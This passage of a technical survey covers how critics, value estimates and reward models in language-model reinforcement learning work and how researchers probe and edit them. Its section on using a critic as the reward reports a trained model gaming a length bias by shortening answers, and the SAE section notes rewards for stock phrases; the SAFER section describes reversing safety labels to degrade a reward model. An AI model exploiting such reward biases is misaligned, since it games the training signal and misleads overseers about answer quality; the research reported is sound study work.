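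The controls support a slightly different conclusion. The word classifier still reached 0.83 without the wording that marks a final answer, so it must have used other differences in the text as well. The figure of 0.70 was also imprecise, with a spread of 0.20 on either side. Several surface features, including completeness, together predict reward well enough that the autoencoder's features needn't represent the quality of the reasoning.

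Completeness can't explain Xu and colleagues' main result, which comes from before the model has written anything. It might partly explain why their probes did better once the answer was finished. A good value estimate should take completeness into account, since an answer that stops halfway earns no reward. But to test whether a probe detects sound reasoning, researchers need to compare equally complete answers.

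### Critics that predict the average

Critics for language models have often forecast poorly, although they should do better than probes because training can adjust the whole network to forecast.

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) trained two language models on mathematics with PPO. They measured the true value at each reasoning step by sampling 256 endings. For the larger model, the critic's estimate was within 0.05 of the true value at most 65 per cent of the time. They also sampled five possible next steps from the same point. For most of training, the critic gave the best step the highest estimate about as often as chance would predict.

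The critic's errors also grew towards the end of the answer. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that it had memorised how answers begin, since the beginnings resemble the training data, and couldn't generalise to the more varied later steps.

However, the critics looked good on a standard measure, explained variance, which is the share of the variation in returns that the estimates account for. Theirs was between 0.7 and 0.9. To see how both results can be true, suppose the model solves one problem 95 per cent of the time and another 5 per cent. A critic that outputs 0.95 throughout every answer to the first problem and 0.05 throughout every answer to the second has an explained variance of 0.81. But it gives every possible next step in an answer the same estimate, so it can't help to choose between them.

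Replacing the critic with the average score of nine sampled endings let the smaller model match PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time, and the larger model in about two thirds. The rest of the training method stayed the same, so poor value estimates had been limiting PPO.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Hista and Numca*, tested how closely critics resemble the one in this example. They froze a language model, sampled answers to about 1,000 mathematics problems, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter critic on the results. They then compared the critic's estimate at each of about 5,000 points within answers with the share of 20 endings sampled from that point that were correct. Their baseline was the average score of 40 answers to the same problem, which gives a single value for every point in every answer to that problem. GRPO, a popular alternative to PPO, uses such an average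 instead of a critic.

| Estimate | Average error |
|---|---|
| Average score for the problem | 0.164 |
| Critic, on new problems | 0.161 |
| Critic, on problems it had trained on | 0.152 |

The critic was hardly more accurate than the average score for the prompt, and most of its estimates were close to that average. Chen and colleagues conclude that critics' estimates collapse to this average.

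The real difference may be a little larger than the table suggests. When the true value is 0.5, the share of correct endings in a sample of 20 misses it by about 0.09 on average, so even a perfect critic would seem to make errors. The estimates for new problems also varied more around the average, which Chen and colleagues attribute mainly to a lack of training. But random variation would have made these estimates less accurate than the average, and they were slightly more accurate, so some of the variation probably reflected real differences between partial answers.

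Results from Hista, an alternative to critics, suggest that the language model's activations contain information that critics don't use. For each partial answer, Hista finds the partial answers to the same problem with the most similar last-layer activations and averages their final scores, giving more weight to closer matches. With a 3-billion-parameter model and general mathematics problems, Hista's average error was 0.145, compared with 0.187 for the critic and 0.208 for the average score. It also beat the critic on science, programming and two other sets of problems. However, Hista looks up the scores of other answers to the same problem, whereas a critic has to store what it learns in its weights, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the contribution of the activations.

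### Why the estimates stay flat

In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared a critic's estimates with the true value at 19 points in each of 64 answers from a language model with 4 billion parameters. They measured the true value by sampling 128 to 256 endings. It often rose or fell sharply from one point to the next, while the critic's estimate barely changed and sometimes moved in the wrong direction. They call this value flattening. The individual answers they plot all have large changes, but the pattern also holds when they compare changes across answers.

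The same effect appeared in FrozenLake, a simple game in which an agent crosses a slippery grid without falling into holes. As the grid grew, the critic's estimates became smoother and less accurate. Since the training settings stayed the same, the critic may have needed more training on larger grids.

Li and colleagues propose two causes. The first comes from the training target. With no discounting and a single reward R at the end, PPO trains the critic to predict R at every token of the answer. If v is the estimate at a token and v̄ is the average estimate over the whole answer, then

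average of (v − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + average of (v − v̄)²

The last term penalises any variation in the estimates within an answer. Suppose the estimates at four points in a correct answer are 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8. The loss is 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34, whereas a constant estimate of 0.5 has a loss of 0.25.

Despite this penalty, estimates that change partway through an answer can have a lower average loss over many answers than flat ones. Suppose every answer starts with a 50 per cent chance of success, and a decisive step halfway through changes this to 90 or 10 per cent with equal probability. A constant estimate of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.25. Correct estimates have the same loss in the first half but only 0.09 in the second, for an average of 0.17. A critic that can recognise the decisive step will therefore learn to change its estimate there. Until it can, any variation adds to the loss,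 and training will tend to flatten the estimates.

The second cause is that training on every token repeats nearly the same update many times, which pushes neighbouring estimates together. The updates are similar because the text up to one token is almost identical to the text up to the next, so the critic's activations are similar too.

Li and colleagues therefore trained the critic at only three points in each answer, 30, 60 and 90 per cent of the way through, with an extra point near the end of very long answers. The critic's squared error at those three stages fell by 36, 11 and 21 per cent. The language model's average accuracy on seven mathematics tests was 45.6 per cent, up from 37.6 per cent with ordinary PPO. A model with 8 billion parameters improved less, from 48.5 to 50.5 per cent.

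The proposed causes don't fully explain why this worked. Choosing the three points at random gave an accuracy of 36.6 per cent, slightly worse than ordinary PPO, even though random points also limit the variance penalty to three estimates and are usually far apart. In a 4,000-token answer, the closest two of three random points are 500 tokens apart on average. Something about the fixed positions must matter too, perhaps that they always include a point near the end.

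### Using a critic as the reward

Other researchers have trained critics that forecast success well enough to replace the reward. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) first trained a 4-billion-parameter language model and its critic with ordinary PPO, using an automatic checker to label about 560,000 answers. They then froze the critic and continued training the language model with the critic's output as its only reward.

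The critic's early estimates mainly reflected the problem, as in the studies by Xu and Chen, but its later estimates also reflected the particular answer. After 256 tokens, its estimates separated answers that would be correct from those that wouldn't with an AUC of 0.958, mostly because they distinguished hard problems from easy ones. Among attempts at the same problem, the AUC started near chance, was 0.60 after 1,024 tokens, and reached 0.84 after 4,096.

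More training seems to account for much of the difference. Over nine snapshots taken during training, the critic's AUC for finished attempts at the same problem rose from 0.765 to 0.842. The researchers also stabilised training by updating the language model only once per batch of answers.

The test was also different. A critic whose estimate moves slowly in the right direction over thousands of tokens can rank attempts at a problem well, even if it can't identify the step where an answer went wrong, so this critic's success is compatible with value flattening. Explained variance is also a poor way to compare critics across studies, because this critic succeeded with a value of only about 0.55, lower than for the critics in *VinePPO*.

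The critic's estimates partly tracked answer length. Among answers to the same problem with the same outcome, longer answers tended to get lower estimates (correlation −0.43). When the researchers used the raw estimate as the reward, the language model's answers became 73 per cent shorter within 100 steps. Length helped the critic predict success because long answers were more often wrong, but shortening an answer doesn't make it correct.

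To prevent this, the researchers subtracted a correction for length and gave a reward of 1 if the result was above a threshold and 0 otherwise. This rule agreed with the checker on 93.4 per cent of 512 answers. With the threshold, the language model earns no extra reward for pushing an estimate further above it. A version with the length correction but no threshold briefly beat ordinary PPO on one competition test, by 29.2 to 25.0 per cent, but lost the gain as the language model exploited the remaining bias.

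After 300 steps, the model trained on the thresholded reward averaged 41.1 per cent on four tests, compared with 41.8 per cent for a model trained with the checker. Both had started at 40.0 per cent, so there was little improvement to compare. The critic could also score unfinished answers. When the researchers cut off training answers at 4,096 tokens, leaving about half incomplete, the critic's reward worked at least as well as the checker's.

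This approach failed when answers were cut off at 1,024 tokens, and accuracy on full-length tests fell from 49.1 to 39.1 per cent. The critic ranks attempts poorly at that stage, but this run also used the raw estimate, so the length bias may have contributed.

### Critics that reason first

Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bringing Value Models Back* that ordinary critics also do too little computation. A critic passes the text through a fixed number of layers before outputting a number. Working out whether a half-finished solution will succeed may take more steps than those layers allow, and a larger critic may not provide enough either. Their theoretical argument concerns the hardest possible cases, so it doesn't show that ordinary mathematics problems are that hard.

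Their experiment supports the idea more directly. They trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the success of one fixed language model, repeating each experiment ten times. Ordinary critics of every size had similar errors, which varied a lot between repetitions. The researchers then trained critics that write out their reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10. These had lower errors than ordinary critics at every size, and the larger ones had lower errors than the smaller ones.

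They were also better at choosing between possible next steps. The table shows how often each kind of critic gave its highest score to the best candidate.

| Candidates | Chance (per cent) | Ordinary critic (per cent) | Reasoning critic (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 60.4 | 71.1 |
| 4 | 25 | 38.8 | 49.2 |
| 8 | 12.5 | 20.4 | 33.2 |

The reasoning critic's advantage over the ordinary critic was larger on unfamiliar problems. Its squared error was 20 per cent lower on problems like those in training, and about 50 per cent lower on a harder mathematics competition and a set of science questions. Even on familiar problems, its typical error was about 0.23, which is large for a probability.

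A language model trained with the reasoning critic averaged 51.9 per cent accuracy on six mathematics tests, compared with 50.4 per cent with an ordinary critic and 50.2 per cent with GRPO. Each training step with the reasoning critic took about 2.1 times as much computation as a standard PPO step. Training an ordinary critic at fewer points improved it without adding layers, so limited computation can't be the only reason that ordinary critics do badly.

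Shan and colleagues also tested GPT-5, without special training for this task. Its average squared error was 0.129, compared with 0.051 for their trained critic, a model with only 8 billion parameters. GPT-5 is good at mathematics, but estimating value also requires knowing how often a particular, weaker model will recover from a mistake or fail at a step that looks easy. GPT-5's error rose to 0.164 when the prompt omitted the model's size and average success rate, and the instruction to infer its abilities from the partial answer. The trained critic's error rose only to 0.058 when it was trained without this help, so it must have learned much of what it needed about the model from examples.

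The reasoning critic is prompted to assess the difficulty of the problem, the model's abilities, and any progress or errors before it estimates the chance of success. In one example, its estimate fell from 0.6 to 0.1 when the model wrongly dismissed a valid solution, and its written reasoning identified the mistake. This reasoning gives readers a possible explanation for a low estimate, whereas an ordinary critic outputs only a number. Researchers could test whether the explanation is the real one by editing the written assessment, for example by deleting the mention of the mistake, and seeing whether the estimate rises.

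## What does a reward model for language models represent?

A critic for a language model has to predict how an unfinished answer will turn out. A reward model normally scores a finished answer, so the dynamics don't matter. But its score still combines what the network has detected about the answer, such as whether it is correct, polite or long, with how much each property raises or lowers the score. We can call these the model's knowledge and its preferences.

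A reward model may give a high score to an answer that contains a false claim because nothing in its activations indicates that the claim is false, or because something does but has little effect on the score. A more capable network might fix the first problem, while the second calls for different training data.

### How preferences become a score

Engineers usually build a reward model from a trained language model. They replace its output layer, which gives a score to every possible next token, with a linear head that produces a single number:

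r = w·h + b

Here h is the last layer's activation vector at the final token of the answer, w contains one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant.

Training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and adjusts both the head and the layers below it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is σ(r_A − r_B). This probability is 73 per cent when r_A is 1 higher than r_B, and 88 per cent when it is 2 higher. The loss described earlier is the negative logarithm of this probability for the answer people chose.

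The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Adding 10 points to the score of every answer to one prompt doesn't change the loss, so a score of 5 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than a score of 3 on another. The loss also can't distinguish between qualities that always occur together, such as length and accuracy if the preferred answer is always both longer and more accurate.

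The formula for the score has the same form as the one for successor features, r = φ·w. But preference training changes h as well as w, so the formula doesn't necessarily separate the model's knowledge (h) from its preferences (w). Suppose people care equally about whether an answer is correct and whether it is polite. One network could store the two facts separately, as h = (correct, polite), with weights of (1, 1). Another could store only their sum, with a weight of 1. Both give every answer the same score. In the first network, setting the second weight to zero removes the preference for politeness. In the second, the preferences are built into the layers below the head. A correct but rude answer has the same final activation as a wrong but polite one, so no change to the head can give them different scores.

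### Which layers produce the score?

Each layer of these networks adds its output to a running total, and h is the final total. A layer has two components: attention, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. If h₀ is the starting total and aₗ and mₗ are the outputs of the two components in layer l, the score is

r = w·h₀ + Σ (w·aₗ + w·mₗ) + b

A network with 32 layers therefore has 64 components, and each contributes a definite number of points. A normalisation step rescales the total before it reaches the head, so the split is exact only if we hold that scaling fixed.

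*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) applied this split to two open reward models that use 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama. Skywork-Reward has a single linear head. ArmoRM scores 19 qualities and combines them with weights that depend on the prompt. Nadaf used the average of its 19 weight vectors, which only approximates how ArmoRM scores an answer.

By this measure, the last layers contribute most. In both models, the last MLP was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of 200 pairs of answers, whether the pairs tested helpfulness, safety or correctness. Nadaf also multiplied the running total by w after each layer to see when the preferred answer's score moved ahead of the other's. In Skywork-Reward, the gap reached half its final size only about 90 per cent of the way through the network. In ArmoRM, it did so earlier, between 64 and 78 per cent of the way through on average, and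 the point varied much more from pair to pair.

Patching gave different results. Nadaf ran each model on the preferred answer, replaced one component's activations with those from the dispreferred answer, and measured how much the score changed. This test used only one pair of answers for each of three qualities. The table shows the rank correlation between the components' linear contributions and their patching effects, ignoring signs.

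| Pair | Skywork-Reward | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

In Skywork-Reward, the last three MLPs contributed most to the score for the helpfulness pair (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points), but patching the first MLP had the largest effect, at 30.31 points. For the correctness pair, patching attention components around a third of the way through the network had the largest effects. Nadaf concludes that linear contributions don't predict causal importance.

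Some disagreement is normal in a deep network. Suppose an early layer detects an insult and a late layer lowers the score as a result. The linear split assigns the whole deduction to the late layer, even though the deduction depends on the early layer too.

However, the patching results are hard to interpret. On helpfulness pairs, the two answers' scores differed by only 6.4 points on average, so an effect of 30 points is far more than we would expect from making the better answer resemble the worse one. The method copies activations by position, so the tenth token of one answer receives activations from the tenth token of the other. In the first layer, this probably leaves each token with a mixture of two unrelated words.

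The near-zero effects of patching the late MLPs are also suspicious. Nadaf suggests that parallel paths compensate for a missing late MLP, but only the normalisation step and the head follow the last MLP. A more likely explanation is that the method copies activations only up to the length of the shorter answer. If the preferred answer was longer, its final token, the only one the head uses, kept its original activations. Patching the last MLP would then have no effect, however much that MLP contributed to the score.

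With three pairs per model and these problems, the negative correlations are weak evidence about where a reward model forms its judgments. The linear split doesn't show this either, because it identifies only the components that add to the score directly.

### Why adding a concept gives a straight line

Nadaf also looked for directions in the activations that represent concepts such as agreement, confidence and hedging. To find one, he averaged the difference in activations between examples that show the concept and examples that don't. He then added different amounts of it to the activations and recorded the score. In Skywork-Reward, the score rose in a nearly perfect straight line, by about one point for each unit of the agreement direction added. Nadaf considers this a strong sign that the network represents the concept as a linear direction.

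By default, though, the method extracts and adds concepts at the last layer, just before the head. If we add α units of a direction v there, the score changes by

α (w·v)

apart from the effect of normalisation. This is a straight line for any direction, even a random one. Its slope is the length of w multiplied by the cosine of the angle between w and v, which Nadaf had already measured. For all six concepts, the slope in Skywork-Reward is between 2.8 and 2.95 times the cosine, so the experiment mostly measured the same angle again. Adding the concept in a middle layer would be more informative, because the later layers would have to turn it into a change in score.

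The directions' labels are also doubtful, because adding either the "confidence" or the "hedging" direction raised the score by a similar amount (0.77 and 0.71 points per unit), even though confidence and hedging are close to opposites. The two directions probably share something else, perhaps a general difference in quality between the examples.

### What sparse autoencoders find

Researchers don't have to choose the concepts in advance if they use a sparse autoencoder. In 2024, researchers trained sparse autoencoders on six layers of a reward model (also called a preference model) with about 7 billion parameters, then looked for the features whose removal changed the score most.

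Many of the features were superficial. Some lowered the score when an answer contained a web address or repeated itself. Others raised it for stock phrases, so adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score considerably. Removing a feature changed the score in the expected direction but usually accounted for only part of the difference between two answers. The model was small and had learned from inconsistent data, so better reward models may rely less on such cues. The researchers examined only the 2,000 pairs with the largest score differences, which may have favoured crude features.

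Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, made the features part of the reward model. Their method, called SARM, has three steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on activations from halfway through a Llama 3 model, using the last token of each sentence in ordinary web text.
2. Discard the second half of the language model and attach a linear head directly to the autoencoder's features.
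3. Keep the autoencoder fixed, and train the head and the remaining layers on about 80,000 preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss.

The score is then Σ zᵢwᵢ, where zᵢ is the strength of feature i and wᵢ is its weight. In the largest version, the dictionary has about 65,000 features, of which at most 192 are active for any answer. GPT-4o generated a description of each feature from passages that activated it. The table gives four examples.

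| Description | Weight (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +8.01 |
| Ethical considerations | +7.06 |
| Derogatory and offensive content | −8.28 |
| Harmful actions and advice | −8.77 |

The weights are easy to read, but the feature descriptions are less certain. One passage that activates the "ethical considerations" feature is a standard closing line that invites the user to ask more questions, so the feature may partly detect polite endings.

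To test whether they could change the model's preferences, Zhang and colleagues took the feature most closely associated with safe answers and multiplied its weight by a constant. The scores of good answers to safety-related prompts rose, while other scores hardly changed, which shows that the feature is active mainly on the intended answers. The change doesn't affect any feature's strength, so in this sense it alters a preference without altering knowledge, but that follows from the formula. Zhang and colleagues plot the shift in scores without giving its size, and they don't test whether the edited model ranks answers better.

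The features themselves may also encode preferences. The autoencoder stays fixed during preference training, but the layers below it change. Those layers could learn to activate the "ethical considerations" feature whenever people are likely to approve of an answer, whatever the reason. Researchers could check for this by comparing each feature's activity on the same answers before and after preference training.

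The design didn't make the model less accurate. On RewardBench 2, a test of how well reward models identify the best answer, the 4-billion-parameter version scored 73.6, compared with 71.8 for a version of Skywork-Reward with nearly twice as many parameters. The score was 68.4 when a randomly initialised layer replaced the trained autoencoder.

If researchers instead add an autoencoder to an ordinary reward model after training, the breakdown is only approximate, because whatever part of the activations the autoencoder fails to reconstruct can also affect the score. *IR³* (2026) reduces this problem by training the autoencoder to be especially accurate along the direction w.

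### Features that identify influential data

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, used sparse autoencoders to study how reward models learn about safety. They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 preference pairs related to safety. They then measured how much more active each autoencoder feature was in preferred answers than in rejected ones. GPT-4o rated the features with the largest differences for relevance to safety, and Shi and colleagues kept the 32 with the top rating.

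A feature's topic doesn't tell us whether the model favours it. According to GPT-4o, the feature with the largest difference score responds to content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. Yet its score was +0.59, which means it was more active in the preferred answers. Perhaps it responds to refusals that mention the harm.

To test the features, Shi and colleagues used them to find the pairs in which the preferred answer seemed safer than the rejected one by the largest margin. They reversed the labels on some of these pairs and trained new reward models. The table shows the 1-billion-parameter model's scores after they reversed 5 per cent of the labels.

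| How they chose the pairs | Safety score | Chat score |
|---|---|---|
| No labels reversed | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| At random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| By the reward model's own scores | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| By the safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 |

Reversing 0.5 per cent of the labels, or about 500 pairs, chosen using the safety features, lowered the safety score to 83.1. Deleting the 4 per cent of pairs with the lowest safety ratings had a smaller, beneficial effect, raising the score to 94.2.

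These results show that the features identify pairs that strongly affect what a new reward model learns about safety. But the researchers never edited the features inside the original model, so the results don't establish whether that model used them to score answers. A classifier that read only the text might have found many of the same pairs. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) makes the general point that, in language models, a feature with a stronger statistical link to a behaviour doesn't necessarily have a larger effect when someone edits it.

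Sparse autoencoders can also describe preferences without a reward model. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) trained one on the differences between numerical summaries of the two answers in each pair. Across seven datasets, they predicted people's choices with an average AUC of 0.67 using 32 readable features per dataset, about four of which were active for each pair. Ordinary reward models reached 0.77. The features therefore achieved about two thirds of the reward models' improvement over chance, although the reward models may have used different information.

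Preferences about refusals also differed between the datasets. In one, where members of the public compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In another, complying with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered it by 14 points. A reward model has to recognise refusals to fit either dataset, but it has to score them lower to fit the first and higher, for such requests, to fit the second. So the same knowledge can support different preferences, whether or not a trained network stores knowledge and preferences separately.

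### What probes can and can't show

In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested more directly what reward models represent. Their benchmark, MRMBench, covers harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each quality, they froze the reward model and trained a linear probe to predict people's ratings from the same activations that the head takes as input.

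The table compares one of the best reward models, GPM, with a baseline reward model made from the same language model, Llama 3.1 8B. The figures are for the easier version of the test, in which the probe chooses between two labels.

| Quality | Baseline (per cent) | GPM (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 80.4 | 90.9 |
| Helpfulness | 66.3 | 71.1 |
| Correctness | 69.4 | 72.6 |
| Coherence | 67.0 | 69.9 |
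| Complexity | 89.1 | 91.1 |
| Verbosity | 79.1 | 82.2 |

The difference was largest for harmlessness. In the harder version, with three labels, GPM averaged 67.0 per cent and the baseline 62.0 per cent. Huo and colleagues conclude that reward models capture human preferences effectively. But they trained the baseline on preference data too, so the comparison doesn't show how much information about human preferences the language model already contained.

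High accuracy may also mean very little for some qualities. Probes on five reward models scored exactly 90.9 per cent on complexity, and probes on five scored 82.1 or 82.2 per cent on verbosity. The simplest explanation is that most test answers have the same label and the probes gave this label to almost every answer. If so, the probes learned hardly anything about these two qualities.

Even a perfect probe wouldn't show that the score depends on the quality, because the probe has its own weights, trained on people's ratings, and these needn't resemble w. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, h has 4,096 dimensions, and the head responds only to the direction of w. Apart from the effect of normalisation, changes to h at right angles to w don't affect the score. So h could encode an answer's length perfectly without length affecting the score.

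Huo and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that decodable information matters. They trained ten reward models, using two language models and between 50,000 and 400,000 preference pairs, and used each reward model to train a chatbot with PPO. Each chatbot started from a model already trained on 100,000 preferred answers, and was compared with that model on each quality. For every quality, the chatbot's win rate correlated strongly (above 0.8) with the probe's accuracy on the reward model. But more preference data probably improved both the reward models' information and their scores, so the correlation doesn't show that the chatbots learned from the information the probes found.

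Huo and colleagues also tried to explain individual scores. For each quality, they found the centres of clusters in the activations. If a new answer's activations were close to a centre, they inferred that its score relied on that quality. But closeness only shows that the answer resembles others in the cluster, so an answer could be close to the "harmful" cluster without its harmfulness affecting the score.

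The distances were still useful for filtering answers during PPO. When the researchers left out answers that were far from every cluster, the chatbot's win rate was 62.5 per cent, compared with 57.3 per cent with standard PPO and 54.3 per cent when they left out the same number of answers at random. This is probably because a reward model's scores are less reliable for unfamiliar answers.

A failed probe isn't conclusive either. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites experiments on 72 combinations of task and language model. In five of those combinations, adding a vector to the activations steered the output even though three decoding methods had failed to read the answer.

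### Preferences that come from the language model

A reward model starts out as a language model, so some of its preferences may not come from the preference data. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They had reward models score a long list of one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and ranked the answers by score.

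One study compared ten leading reward models, some made from Meta's Llama and others from Google's Gemma 2. It used psychologists' lists of words about agency, which concerns individual goals ("freedom", "success"), and communion, which concerns relationships ("love", "friends"). Across many versions of a question asking for the best thing, the Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing, so the models weren't just scoring certain words higher regardless of the question.

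The difference is one of degree. Among their ten highest-scoring words, the Gemma models averaged five about communion and none about agency, while the Llama models averaged 3.7 and 2.3.

Christian and colleagues found the same pattern in the language models themselves when they compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assigned to 82 nouns as answers. Llama again favoured agency words and Gemma communion words, both in the versions trained to follow instructions and in those trained only to predict text.

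They also expressed the difference between two language models as a reward. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the ideal trained model multiplies each answer's original probability by an amount that grows exponentially with its reward. We can therefore work backwards. If Gemma gives a word probability p and Llama gives it q, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama is proportional to

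log q − log p

plus a constant for each prompt. This formula gives too much importance to words that neither model would say. If p is one in a billion and q is one in a million, the difference is 6.9, although neither model would ever choose the word. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied the difference by the average of p and q. That reduces this example to about 0.000003, while a word that goes from 5 to 40 per cent scores 0.47.

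"Freedom" was the highest-scoring word, and "Love" scored lowest apart from a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 comparisons between Llama and Gemma models of different sizes, and the gap generally grew with size.

To see whether preference data could remove the difference, the researchers trained their own reward models from the two small language models, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the difference shrank early in training but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through, before it had disappeared. With a second dataset, they varied the number of pairs from 13,000 to 106,000. More data reduced the difference, and about 100,000 pairs seemed to be needed to largely overcome it.

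That figure isn't a general threshold. A reward model made from Qwen, another language model, still differed from the Llama one after about 100,000 pairs. Other researchers' Llama and Gemma reward models still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs. However, their training method was designed to preserve the original models' ability to generate text, which may also have preserved their biases.

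The Bradley–Terry loss helps explain why the bias can last. It constrains only the differences in score between answers that appear together in the data, and few pairs are likely to compare love with freedom. The scores of other answers depend on how the network generalises, which depends on what it learned as a language model. For example, if people usually prefer answers that are also likely under the language model, the reward model could learn to give likely answers higher scores in general. This is only a possibility, and Christian and colleagues say researchers still need to find out how reward models inherit these values.

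Whatever the mechanism, the result complicates the distinction between knowledge and preference. A model trained only to predict text represents which words are likely to come next. After preference training, some of that information affects which answers score well, even if the preference data give no reason for it.

### Can we separate knowledge from preference?

We can't separate what a reward model detects from what it prefers using its scores alone. Suppose one model detects half of all false claims and deducts 4 points for each one it detects, while another detects all of them and deducts 2 points for each. Both deduct an average of 2 points per false claim. If we know which claims each model detected, we can work out its preference, just as we can work out a reward function from values when we know the dynamics. Otherwise, when a model deducts nothing for a false claim, we can't tell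 whether it missed the claim or doesn't penalise it.

Some information can be decoded from a reward model, most clearly whether an answer is harmful. The head's preferences are even easier to read, since its weight vector w is part of the network. But w contains only the weights on the last layer's activations, and earlier layers may already have combined several facts into a general estimate of quality.

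There is some evidence that a reward model's last layer may mainly represent how good an answer is overall. For each of four qualities, Nadaf averaged the difference in last-layer activations between preferred and dispreferred answers. In Skywork-Reward, the resulting directions were similar, with cosines between 0.53 and 0.92. This could also happen if the preferred answers in each set were better in several ways at once.

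This overlap limits how independently we can edit the two. Changing w never changes the activations below it, so an edit to the head leaves the model's knowledge intact. But it may change more than one preference. Suppose v is a direction of length 1 that represents verbosity. To stop the head from responding to it, we can replace w with

w − (w·v)v

If the direction for correctness has a cosine of 0.5 with v, and w·v is 1, the edit also reduces the reward for each unit of correctness by 0.5. Nadaf proposes such edits but hasn't tested them or checked whether a language model trained on the edited scores would behave differently.

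SARM comes closer to independent editing, because each feature has its own weight and only a few features are active at a time. But removing the preference for "freedom" over "love" would still require first finding features that represent it. If the bias comes from how the lower layers activate many different features, changing a single weight won't remove it.

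## What happens when a learned objective is edited?

Changing one weight in a reward model's head immediately changes the score of every answer that depends on it. Updating a value function after a reward changes takes more work, because a new reward in one state affects the correct values of all the states that lead there, and may also change what the agent should do.

### Editing a reward and editing a value

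Suppose room A has two exits. One leads to room B and then to room C, which gives a reward of 1. The other leads to room D, which gives a reward of 0.5. The episode ends after C or D, and γ is 0.9, so the agent goes to C. Now someone sets C's reward to zero.

| | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) | Next room from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | B |
| Only the estimate for C set to 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0 | B |
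| New reward carried back, old policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| New reward, new policy | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | D |

In the second row, an agent that compares the values of neighbouring rooms still heads for B, because nothing has corrected B's estimate. Carrying the change back gives the third row. If the rewards change by Δr and the policy stays the same, the values change by

ΔV = (I − γP)⁻¹ Δr

This calculation depends on the dynamics, which is why removing the same reward had different effects in the two A/B worlds earlier. It also assumes the agent still follows the old policy, so the result is out of date as soon as the agent turns towards D. The same problem arises with successor features when w changes.

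If training continues with the old reward, an edited value doesn't last. Each time the agent leaves C, the TD error is 1, which pushes the estimate back up. Meanwhile, the step from B to C has an error of −0.9, so if B had another exit, PPO would temporarily make the agent less likely to choose C. If training has finished, editing a separate PPO critic doesn't affect behaviour.

With a reward model, there are no earlier values to correct, but the policy still has to change. A chatbot trained on the old scores will behave as before until it is trained on the new ones.

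### Moving the cheese

The best-known editing experiment on a game-playing agent changed the policy directly. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained with PPO. In training, the goal was cheese that was always near the top-right corner of the maze. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner.

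One layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations. The researchers picked out 11 channels by eye that seemed to track the cheese. To check, they replaced these channels' activations with those from other mazes and looked at the agent's most likely action at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide. That action changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore carry mostly the location of the cheese.

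The researchers then set one of 32,768 activations to +5.5, at the grid position matching a chosen square. The agent often went to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn, and took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the actions on the direct path to it. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11.

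These figures are probabilities per step, not success rates. If every step had a probability of 0.647, the agent would follow a ten-step path exactly about 1 per cent of the time, although it could still arrive after a detour. Squares far from the usual route to the corner were harder to target. Putting real cheese on a square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of detecting cheese.

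Editing the channels changes where the network registers the cheese, not how strongly it favours cheese. This is closer to editing information about the world than to editing a reward, although Mini and colleagues describe the channels as representations of a goal. Another of their experiments supports this interpretation. When they subtracted the difference between the activations with and without cheese, the agent became much less likely to go to the cheese. The effect was often the same as if the network couldn't detect the cheese. Adding the difference didn't make the agent seek cheese more, although it might have if the difference represented the strength of a preference.

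One advantage of the edit is that the researchers changed only one location, and the later layers computed new actions for squares all over the maze. Similarly, when Bush and colleagues decoded a Sokoban agent's plan after their edits, they found that it had planned the longer route. In both cases, the network helped carry the change back, but neither experiment tested a critic's estimates.

### Steering an agent with a new reward

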